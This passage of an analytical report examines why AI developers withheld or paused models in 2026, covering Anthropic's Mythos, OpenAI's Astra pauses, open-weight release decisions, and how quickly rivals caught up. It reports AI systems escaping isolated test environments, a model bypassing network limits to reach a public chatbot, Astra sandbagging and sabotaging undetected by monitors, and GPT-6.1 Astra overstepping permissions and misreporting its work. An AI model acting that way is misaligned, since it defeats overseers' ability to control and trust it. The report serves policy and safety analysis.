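Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that nine days after the announcement, Anthropic instead gave customers Opus 4.7, which beat Opus 4.6 but not Mythos Preview. Mythos-level abilities became generally available only with the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released by mid-August. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Fable 5 has the same weights as another new model, Mythos 5, but blocks a broader range of requests. Anthropic called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had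 trained. Within about four months, the public could therefore use a model whose weights were at least as capable as those Anthropic had held back in April, though filters blocked some uses.

That protection depends on the filters working. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that it had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in the filters that screen for help with chemical and biological weapons. A developer that replaces restricted access with filters may therefore have less protection than it believes.

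### Astra and the first training pause

OpenAI had started to slow its training before it had any evidence that a model might be Critical. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-capable tools on its research machines, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

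OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, although the incident had made them more urgent. Two weeks later, it wrote that it had paused the training after the incident to harden its systems. The worrying results from Astra arrived in the same period, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the slowdown each event caused.

Astra had no part in the break-in. OpenAI tested it over a few days in early August and concluded on the evening of the 6th that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities. It published this conclusion the next day. It also voluntarily informed the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Without waiting for proof that Astra was dangerous, OpenAI stopped any work on the model that lacked isolated test environments, restricted network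 access and other new controls. It also added automated monitors that read the model's reasoning whenever it acted as an agent.

As of 18 August, many of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. It restarted its large reinforcement learning run on 28 August. That run was meant for future versions of Astra, so the longest part of the pause mainly delayed those versions.

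On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, the set of known flaws in Chrome's V8 software. Mythos Preview had gained full control in about half of those cases. Astra's training data might have included information about those flaws, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra was able to run its own code much more often than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far less text. It also found two previously unknown flaws during this test and used them in an attack.

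Experts then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra built one attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. OpenAI described Astra as able to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems, which is close to one of the two ways a model can meet its definition of Critical. The examples OpenAI published cover only a few such systems.

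Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had to judge that its safeguards would work against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model itself. To test for unauthorised actions, it gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left open a forbidden shortcut, attacking the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried the shortcut in 56% of tests, while Astra never tried it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

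These results are encouraging, but a perfect score on the shortcut test is weak evidence about how Astra will behave in unfamiliar situations. Six days after the release, OpenAI updated Astra's system card to explain how the test related to the model's training, and warned that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability. Astra is also better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. OpenAI was relying partly on monitors to make the release safe, but when it instructed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage that those monitors missed.

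OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its public warning. It first limited access to businesses so that they could fix flaws in their software, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities, and defenders were to get wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users it considered high-risk, and warned other users that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

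OpenAI needed less time than Anthropic partly because it had started earlier. It had strengthened its protections against hacking with every release since February, when it first released a model it treated as High in that category. Crossing this earlier threshold gave it about six months to prepare before Astra.

### The second training pause

Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the safeguards OpenAI built after July soon proved insufficient. On 20 September, a model that was supposed to train without live internet access found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the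 gap was closed and had tested the system further.

The incident was an early test of OpenAI's rule, announced in August, that staff should pause an activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. The run failed to stop automatically, which left staff confused about whether it should have stopped. They ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitors would detect it if it did. The monitors raised an alert, but staff responded too slowly to meet the rule.

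The whole pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's November account of its safety reviews. When training resumed, frontier models no longer had any internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had kept a few limited connections after July for purposes such as logging. It tightened the rule because its own AI agents, when set to attack the training environment, found flaws in almost every service that provided such a connection.

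OpenAI had paused training of the model that got around the restrictions. It later decided never to resume, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision about the model's behaviour rather than a dangerous ability. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of its task and for telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

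OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which draws on *Wall Street Journal* reporting, describes how the model would continue with a task without asking for permission and sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. It was also less reliable than its predecessor at explaining its own work, which made acting without permission a worse problem, because users can't correct what the model did if its report is false.

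GPT-6.1 Astra had this failure but was also less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, where a model gives up before finishing a task. Suppose a user asks an agent to update a customer database, but the agent's account lacks permission. A lazy agent stops at once, while an overeager one looks for another employee's password. The user wants the agent to try any permitted routes and then ask. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and getting it to persist through obstacles.

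No threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers this kind of failure. OpenAI applied a separate standard, which Jain called an "extremely high bar" for safety and alignment. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had presented GPT-6 Astra as its best-aligned model and particularly praised its respect for limits. The next version was worse at respecting limits, so a developer can't assume that good behaviour will carry over to the next version.

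OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, a month after it had planned to launch the version it dropped.

### Model 2

Anthropic's reasons for keeping Model 2 internal are less clear. Anthropic wrote in its 14 August Risk Report that the model was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that the company had no current plans to release it. It told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and tests without intending to release them.

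Others interpreted the decision as a safety measure. The Axios headline paired Anthropic's rising estimate of AI risks with its lack of plans to release the model. The OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, explicitly states that Anthropic withheld Model 2 because of growing concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity. That summary is AI-generated and contradicts what the company told Axios.

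Anthropic's explanation fits the other facts fairly well. The Risk Report describes another internal model, Model 1, which is about as capable as the Mythos models. Anthropic doesn't expect to deploy that model widely either, even among its own staff. Model 2 was only slightly ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capability index, so it would have been a modest upgrade for most customers. However, Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily for programming, agent work and producing data, which is a lot of use for an exploratory version.

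thezvi suggests several possible motives. Anthropic may have specialised the model for internal work, considered it too dangerous to release, or worried that releasing it would help others catch up. thezvi also mentions the relatively low adoption of Fable 5, which would weaken the commercial case for a release. Without evidence that a danger decided the matter, Model 2 shouldn't count as a model withheld for safety.

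### Whether the announcements are marketing

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also advertising how capable the model is. Critics accused OpenAI of hype over GPT-2 in 2019, and AI companies have more to gain from such attention now. Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock market listings when OpenAI announced its August pause. An investor may well read a warning about a model's hacking abilities as proof of a technical lead.

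Some of the announcements were also promotional. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with a chart that showed the withheld Mythos Preview outperforming it. When OpenAI launched Astra, it claimed that the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models and meaningfully approximated artificial general intelligence. Restricted access also lets a company introduce its best model to large organisations that may become paying customers.

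In April, outsiders also couldn't check most of what Anthropic had found, because publishing unpatched flaws would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues tried to make up for this by publishing hashes of some of the documents that described the flaws. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and any change to the text would almost certainly change the code. Anthropic promised to publish the documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw. Anyone can then use the hashes to confirm that the documents existed in April.

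Anthropic provided some evidence immediately. It gave full details of the OpenBSD flaw, and the makers of the widely used video software FFmpeg had already fixed three other flaws that the model had found. Security contractors checked 198 of the model's reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. Anthropic paid these contractors, but the AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview independently and confirmed that it was better at hacking than earlier models, though how much better is open to dispute. Anthropic also described a case in which the model found a flaw but couldn't turn it into a working attack, which suggests that the company wasn't simply advertising the model.

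OpenAI acknowledged that the slowdown was costly, but it hasn't published a figure that outsiders could compare with the value of the publicity. Still, stopping reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks is an expensive way to get publicity, especially when a competitor has refused to slow down.

The marketing theory explains the GPT-6.1 Astra case least well. OpenAI sells its models as agents that can work for hours with little supervision, yet it told the public that its newest one overstepped its permissions and gave less reliable accounts of its work. This admission concerned exactly the quality that business customers need in an agent. A company might still hope to look responsible by making it, and the announcement came the day before Sam Altman and other AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Anthropic's disclosure of Model 2 also fits the theory poorly, since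 it appeared in a 186-page risk report and there was no product for customers to buy.

Commercial motives probably shaped how the companies announced their decisions more than what they decided. The abilities of Mythos Preview and Astra were largely real. It is much harder to judge whether the companies restricted the models in the right way and for the right length of time, because outsiders can't know what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April with the filters it had then.

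### How the cases compare

| Case | What the developer held back | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | The larger versions | Up to nine months | No strong evidence of misuse |
| Mythos Preview | General access | About four months at most, for comparable abilities | Fable 5, with broader filters |
| First OpenAI pause | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Stricter isolation and monitoring |
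| Astra | Release, and any work without the new controls | 27 days until release | New safeguards and limits on hacking use |
| Second OpenAI pause | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | A closed gap and no live internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The whole model | No release | OpenAI moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Model 2 | All outside access | No release planned as of August | Nothing so far |

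Most of this withholding was temporary or partial. In 2026, developers ended restrictions once they believed they had enough protection, not because they had found the models less dangerous than feared. How long a delay lasted therefore depended largely on how quickly the company could build safeguards, as well as on how dangerous the model was.

The written frameworks explain only some of these decisions. OpenAI's framework called for action on Astra, but Anthropic's did not require the company to restrict Mythos Preview, and GPT-6.1 Astra failed a standard outside OpenAI's framework. The companies therefore sometimes chose to be more cautious than their rules required. The list also includes only decisions that became public, so it would miss any case in which a company was worried by its test results but released the model without saying so.

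In every 2026 case where a company cited a danger, the evidence came from a model it was already training or had finished. Anthropic announced its restriction of Mythos Preview six weeks after it began using the model internally. OpenAI had only a few days of test results when it warned about Astra.

Both companies also had other models to sell. Anthropic could offer Opus 4.6 and then Opus 4.7 instead of Mythos Preview, and OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra when it cancelled GPT-6.1. Neither has yet had to choose between releasing a dangerous model and going a year without a competitive one on the market.

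## Deciding whether to publish the weights

OpenAI kept Astra's weights on its own servers throughout, so it could pause work on the model, tighten its controls and release the model in stages. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these options. If somebody discovers a dangerous ability a month later, the developer can warn people and stop offering the download, but it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

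Publishing the weights calls for a stricter test than offering hosted access. Filters, monitoring and account bans work only on servers that the developer controls, and anyone who has the weights can train the model further so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Since the developer can't count on any of these safeguards, the model's dangerous capabilities themselves have to be below the threshold.

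A model with published weights also has to stay below the threshold for dangerous capabilities while other people improve it with better tools and further training, perhaps for years. If such improvements took a hosted model past the threshold, the developer could add filters or retire it.

Once a model's weights are published, it is easy to start training it further. Meta published the weights of its model Muse Spark Open in October 2026, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes the accompanying tools for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Honest users need these tools to adapt the model to their work, but others can use them to train away its refusals. Although the model has 816 billion weights, it runs on two Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model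 to Date* (2026). People can therefore run it at home, where no company sees what they ask it.

### Zuckerberg's test

Zuckerberg strongly favoured open weights when Patel interviewed him in April 2024, but he hadn't committed Meta to publishing everything. He said he would hold a model back after "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" if Meta felt that sharing it would be irresponsible. When Patel asked what such a change might be, Zuckerberg replied that the question was which bad behaviours Meta would be unable to mitigate, rather than which ones a model showed.

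He was thinking of social media. Meta sorts harmful posts into 18 or 19 categories and has built AI systems to find each kind. This works because Meta runs the network. It can delete a published post and change a filter the day after people find a way around it, but it can't do either for a model that runs on somebody else's computer.

Patel pointed out that if the mitigation is fine-tuning, anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model again and remove it. Zuckerberg agreed, and said he expected most people to use the standard version and some people acting in bad faith to strip out its protections. That is a reasonable answer for harms that depend on how many people misuse a model, such as spam, but it doesn't address Patel's example of a user growing smallpox, because one person is enough to cause that harm.

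The test still makes sense if "mitigate" covers only measures that still work after someone downloads the weights. Zuckerberg mentioned one such measure for biological weapons, which is to keep certain knowledge out of the training data. But a user can supply missing knowledge through fine-tuning or let the model search the web. Hacking ability is even harder to leave out, because in Mythos Preview it emerged from general skill at programming and reasoning. Other measures don't involve the model, such as patched software, vaccines, and controls on laboratory materials. These take time, and the developer doesn't control most of them.

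Understood this way, the test requires a developer to find out how dangerous a skilled person could make its model, including by removing its refusals. The developer can try this itself before it publishes the weights.

### OpenAI trains its own model to do harm

OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, which it published in August 2025 as one of its first two open-weight language models since GPT-2. Sam Altman had postponed the release in July for more safety tests, because the company wouldn't be able to take the weights back. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI describe the main experiment, which used a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

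The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with dangerous requests, until it almost never refused. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cyberattack. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them, giving it access to a web browser. For cyberattack, they trained it on hacking exercises in which it had to break into a system and retrieve hidden text.

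The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High threshold in both fields. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have added slightly to the biological abilities already available, but it didn't substantially advance them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model hadn't reached High, and these results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

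This experiment answers Patel's objection, because it measures the model after an attacker has worked on it. OpenAI also has better training methods than almost any attacker, so the test probably overstated what most people could have done with the model that summer. It is less informative about later years, because attackers can keep working on the model, using whatever training methods and supporting software other people have invented by then. The result also depends on OpenAI having rated o3 correctly.

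Other developers have acknowledged the same weakness without treating it as a reason to keep a model private. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. That September, its researchers warned in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that further fine-tuning could compromise a public model's built-in protections.

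### What a delay is worth

Because publishing can't be undone, a developer may do better to wait even when it thinks the model is probably safe. In an invented example, publishing a model brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods but has a 5% chance of enabling a catastrophe with a harm of 400. By the end of the first period, further tests would show whether the model is safe.

| Decision | Calculation | Expected value |
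|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 20 − 0.05 × 400 | 0 |
| Test for one period, then publish if the model is safe | 0.95 × 10 | 9.5 |
| Host the model while testing, then publish if it is safe | 10 − 0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 10 | 17.5 |

The developer gives up the whole benefit of the first period by waiting, but avoids an expected harm of 20. The last row is based on the assumptions that hosting the model brings as much benefit as publishing it, and that a dangerous hosted model does only a tenth as much harm as a published one before the developer withdraws it. If so, the developer should offer hosted access first and publish the weights later. Hosting has a smaller advantage if many users need the weights themselves, for example to keep medical records on their own machines.

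Publishing at once has the higher expected value if the chance of catastrophe is below about 2.6%, because the benefit lost by waiting outweighs the harm avoided. Waiting is also slightly worse than publishing immediately if the tests would detect only half of the dangerous models, since it is then worth 9.5 − 0.025 × 390, or −0.25. A delay may therefore achieve nothing without a demanding test, such as malicious fine-tuning.

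Zuckerberg writes in Meta's manifesto *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026) that even a two-month lead is extremely valuable, and warns that any policy that slows American releases by a month could let foreign models race ahead. Delay would have to do a lot of harm to change the decision in the example. Waiting would still be worth 4.75 if the delay halved the benefit of the second period. Zuckerberg also accepts that taking longer to reduce a new risk may be safer when American companies are more than a few months ahead.

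### Counting only the added harm

The harm of 400 should include only what the model adds. Marginal risk is the harm that a release would cause beyond what people can already do with existing models, search engines and textbooks:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

If an attacker could already do nine-tenths of the damage with similar public weights, the harm added by publishing in the example falls from 400 to 40. Publishing now is then worth 20 − 2, or 18, while waiting is worth only 9.5. A model that is too dangerous to publish one year can therefore be acceptable to publish the next, even if its abilities haven't changed.

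The estimated marginal risk of publishing a model's weights depends on which models it is compared with. A stronger hosted model is a poor baseline because its developer can filter requests and withdraw the model, and neither obstacle applies to an attacker who has open weights. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3 to judge whether it reached a threshold, and with other open models to judge what it added. Two models with similar overall scores may also differ greatly in one dangerous skill, so a general ranking is only a rough guide to marginal risk.

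By October 2026, strong open models were already available. Leaving aside two new American models, Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam, Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, counts more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that were better than the best Western ones. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 in July, and its competitor Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August. Meta claims that Muse Spark Open rivals the leading Chinese systems and sometimes outperforms them, according to The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition*. If Muse Spark Open is only about as capable as models anyone could already download, publishing its weights probably adds little risk.

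But if existing models reduce the harm a release adds, they probably reduce the benefit it adds too, which advocates of publishing mention less often. If people already get nine-tenths of the benefit from existing models, the benefit in the example falls from 10 to 1 per period. Publishing now is then worth 2 − 2, or 0, and waiting is worth 0.95, so waiting is the better choice again. A developer can't fairly count only the harm its release adds while crediting that release with all the benefits of open models.

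### The case for openness

Open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims. Researchers can rerun its tests, study the model's internals and publish their findings without asking for access. The assessors that OpenAI hired in 2026, by contrast, see only what the company agrees to show them. Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta also considers what others observe in its published models when it decides whether it can open-source the next one. Those observations are real evidence, but they come too late to inform the decision to publish the model being studied.

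Zuckerberg's second argument is that open weights help defenders. He suggested to Patel that a very capable AI would be like a hacker who had travelled back a year or two in time and already knew which security holes people would discover. Society has dealt with such holes partly through open-source software, which many people can inspect and which banks, hospitals and governments can all update. In the manifesto, he argues that if everyone had an AI with superhuman hacking skills, they could all use it to repair their own systems. He cites Hugging Face, which relied on widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities during a security incident. Defenders who have the weights don't need a company's approval to use the model, and a company's filters can't block their work by misclassifying it as an attack.

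When Patel asked how open models would stop somebody from causing mayhem, Zuckerberg answered that a weaker AI would succeed less often against a system protected by a stronger one. That requires defenders to have the stronger AI, or much more computing power, and to use it first. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview on the day it announced the model, with nearly all the flaws it had found still unpatched, attackers could have started using the model at the same time as defenders, and an attacker needs only one machine that nobody has updated.

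Zuckerberg now proposes that developers give the government engineers and checkpoints from unfinished training runs, so that the government can secure critical systems before a release. This would give defenders a head start, which was also Anthropic's aim for Project Glasswing. The proposal is good, but it implies that giving everyone a model at the same time isn't enough.

The argument from defence is weaker for biology, because society can't update people's immune systems overnight. In 2024, Zuckerberg admitted that he didn't know whether everything worked like computer security, and thought it made sense for people to focus on bioweapons. In 2026, he recommended controlling the physical production of harmful materials and developing cures faster. He added that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a serious problem, but that the strategy should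 change if harmful examples began to appear. A company can adopt this approach with a hosted model, but if it publishes the weights, they will already be public when the first harmful example appears.

The argument Zuckerberg cares about most concerns the concentration of power. He told Patel that concentrated AI could be as dangerous as widespread AI, and that he stayed up at night worrying about an untrustworthy government or company having a much stronger system than anyone else's. In the manifesto's thought experiment, if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now.

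Giving everyone the same weights doesn't give them equal power, however, because some can run many more copies than others. Zuckerberg makes a similar point when he warns that a self-improving AI could become efficient enough to outweigh everyone else combined, even with a fraction of the world's computing power. His argument is still a serious objection to a few companies keeping the strongest models for themselves. But it is a better reason to make sure good open models exist than to publish a particular model before anyone knows how dangerous it is.

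### From Llama to Muse

Meta has become more cautious in practice than in its arguments. When it launched Llama 4 in 2025, Zuckerberg told Patel, "We build what we want, and then we open-source it." By the end of July, he was writing that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025).

In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, and kept the weights private. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes this as a clean break from Llama, although Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include open models. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the remaining risk acceptable for a model deployed within its own assistant, Meta AI. That finding would not automatically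 apply to published weights, because Meta can monitor and change its own assistant but not the copies that other people download.

According to the manifesto, Meta would resume releasing "some" open models, and its independent directors would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them. On the same day, Meta published Muse Glimmer, a small model distilled from Muse. It also promised to release an open version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg*. Meta released that version, Muse Spark Open, in October.

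| Model | Launched in 2026 | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April | Private |
| Muse Glimmer, 30 billion weights | August | Public |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September | Private at launch |
| Muse Wonder and Wonder Full | October | Private |
| Muse Spark Open, 816 billion weights | October | Public |

Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta wouldn't say at launch whether it would release Muse Spark 1.3 openly. Meta was clearer about Muse Wonder, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally doesn't release its most advanced technology openly, for security and performance reasons.

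In effect, Meta now publishes smaller or older models and keeps its best ones private. Muse Spark Open came out more than nine weeks after Meta promised it, when the company already had Muse Spark 1.3 and Wonder. This policy has some of the advantages of hosting first in the invented example, because a developer can learn from hosted use before it publishes the weights. It also suits a company that wants to sell access to its best model, so it isn't clear how much of the caution is about safety.

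In an interview described in The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*, Zuckerberg attacked other companies for "training more advanced models, and then not even releasing them", which he called "quite dangerous". He acknowledged that Meta doesn't open-source everything either. The two positions are compatible, since a company can release a model as a hosted service without publishing its weights. But hosting lets Meta decide who uses the model and on what terms, so it spreads power much less than open weights would. Zuckerberg has also promised a private mode in which even Meta couldn't see what a user's agent was doing. Meta could still shut that service down, but it would lose much of the monitoring that makes hosted access safer than open weights.

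Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because its weights would be public. It reported strong safeguards in every risk category it measured, and said the model met the release thresholds in its safety framework. The extra training helps with people who use the standard version, but does little about the people Zuckerberg and Patel discussed in 2024, who would fine-tune the model to remove it. In its announcement, Meta didn't mention removing the model's refusals and trying to make it more dangerous, as OpenAI did with its own model. Meta published detailed results in a model card along with the weights, but said the full evaluation report would come later. If outside researchers find a serious mistake in that report, Meta won't be able to withdraw the model.

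## How rivals and internal use weaken the effect of withholding

A developer can stop people from misusing its own model by keeping it private, but attackers may be able to use another company's. In the earlier example, a developer could publish its weights now or wait. Publishing brought a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, with a 5% chance of enabling a catastrophe with a harm of 400. If an equally capable model is already public, publishing adds no harm. Publishing now is then worth 20 and waiting is worth only 10, because waiting gives up the first period's benefit and prevents nothing. The existing model would also reduce the benefit, but publishing now is still better as long as some benefit is left.

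Every developer can reason this way. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, neither has published, and each thinks there is a probability q that the other is about to. Publishing now adds harm only if the other developer holds back, so it is worth 20 − 20(1 − q), or 20q. Waiting is worth 9.5 if the other developer also waits and 10 if it publishes, which averages 9.5 + 0.5q. Publishing is better when q is above about 49%. So if each developer thinks the other is slightly more likely than not to publish, both publish and the public faces the full 5% risk. With the same models, both would wait and finish their tests if each trusted the other to wait.

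A company that wants to release its model has a reason to overestimate how soon its rivals will release theirs. OpenAI's rival-release clause guards against this by requiring OpenAI to confirm that a rival has released a model before lowering its own safeguards.

### How long the head start lasted

Withholding a model can give defenders time to prepare, even if rivals eventually catch up. Claude Mythos Preview is the best case for measuring that time, because several organisations tested its successors and competitors on hacking. Anthropic expected many other companies to develop such models within six to 12 months, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, but the first ones took less time.

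| Model | Weights | Evidence of similar hacking ability | Time after the announcement of Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Private | Far above the earlier trend in British government tests, like Mythos Preview | About 5 weeks |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | Private | Beat Mythos Preview on ExploitBench | About 3 months |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Public | Builds complete attacks without human help | 4 to 5 months |

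The result for GPT-5.5 comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI estimated in February that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and that both companies' models substantially exceeded that pace. Mythos Preview kept some advantage. A newer version completed the simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, and it was the only model to complete the simulation with industrial control systems. But Anthropic's closest competitor was never far behind, and Anthropic couldn't have stopped it from developing the ability by withholding its own model.

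OpenAI put filters and access checks on its models, so the more important date for attackers is when open-weight models gained similar abilities. In June, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged similar in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open models four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks. In the simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 only did about as well as Opus 4.5, putting it around seven months behind, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

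In July, a co-founder of the security company Semgrep told SC Media that no open model was close to Mythos at producing working exploits. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 the next month. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete attacks on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the open model most capable of hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. That would be January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 may still have been somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview overall.

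Withholding Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders about four or five months before attackers could download a similar model. In that time, the organisations in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But a head start is worth much less if fixes reach users slowly, because users aren't protected until they install a fix, and a published fix can show attackers where the flaw is. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, had GLM-5.3 study fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users. With $1,000 of computing, the model built an attack that could read any file on the computer of someone who just opened a web page. It did this for six recent Firefox releases.

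Some people doubt that defenders needed the time. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April, since little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3 came out. By the end of October, after a wave of serious vulnerabilities that people called "Black October", he still largely stood by this, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word (Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). His comparison is also flawed because GLM-5.3 came out after defenders had spent months repairing software with the help of Mythos Preview. The quiet in September is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened in April, when almost none of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had found were patched.

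### What pushes companies to release

Frontier companies are so close together that even a short delay can use up much of a company's lead. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has given up revenue or large parts of its lead at many points to make choices in line with its mission.

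Investors add to the pressure. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a report by The Information that some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings. Anthropic repeatedly warned investors before its shares began trading in November that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Its share price doesn't yet show that investors punish caution. The shares fell below their initial price on 24 November, the day Axios published worrying claims about the company's unreleased models, but rose 5% on 30 November, when Amodei announced the delay. Both changes came in the first weeks of trading and could have had other causes.

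Customers complain about safeguards more directly, because they notice mistaken refusals. In September, Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models after criticism of their cost, their data-sharing terms and their readiness to refuse legitimate requests. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the update cut interventions on medical or biology questions by 85%. That figure doesn't show whether the filters became more accurate or just weaker, which could let more dangerous requests through. Meanwhile, OpenAI was warning customers that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, which gave them a reason to try Anthropic's models.

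Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares this with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Scientists showed more restraint in 1975, when they met at Asilomar to agree on precautions for new DNA technologies, but they weren't competing for customers. AI companies, unlike Boeing, publish many of their models' failings, so the comparison is more useful as a warning about incentives than as a description of what they have done.

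### What pushes them to hold back

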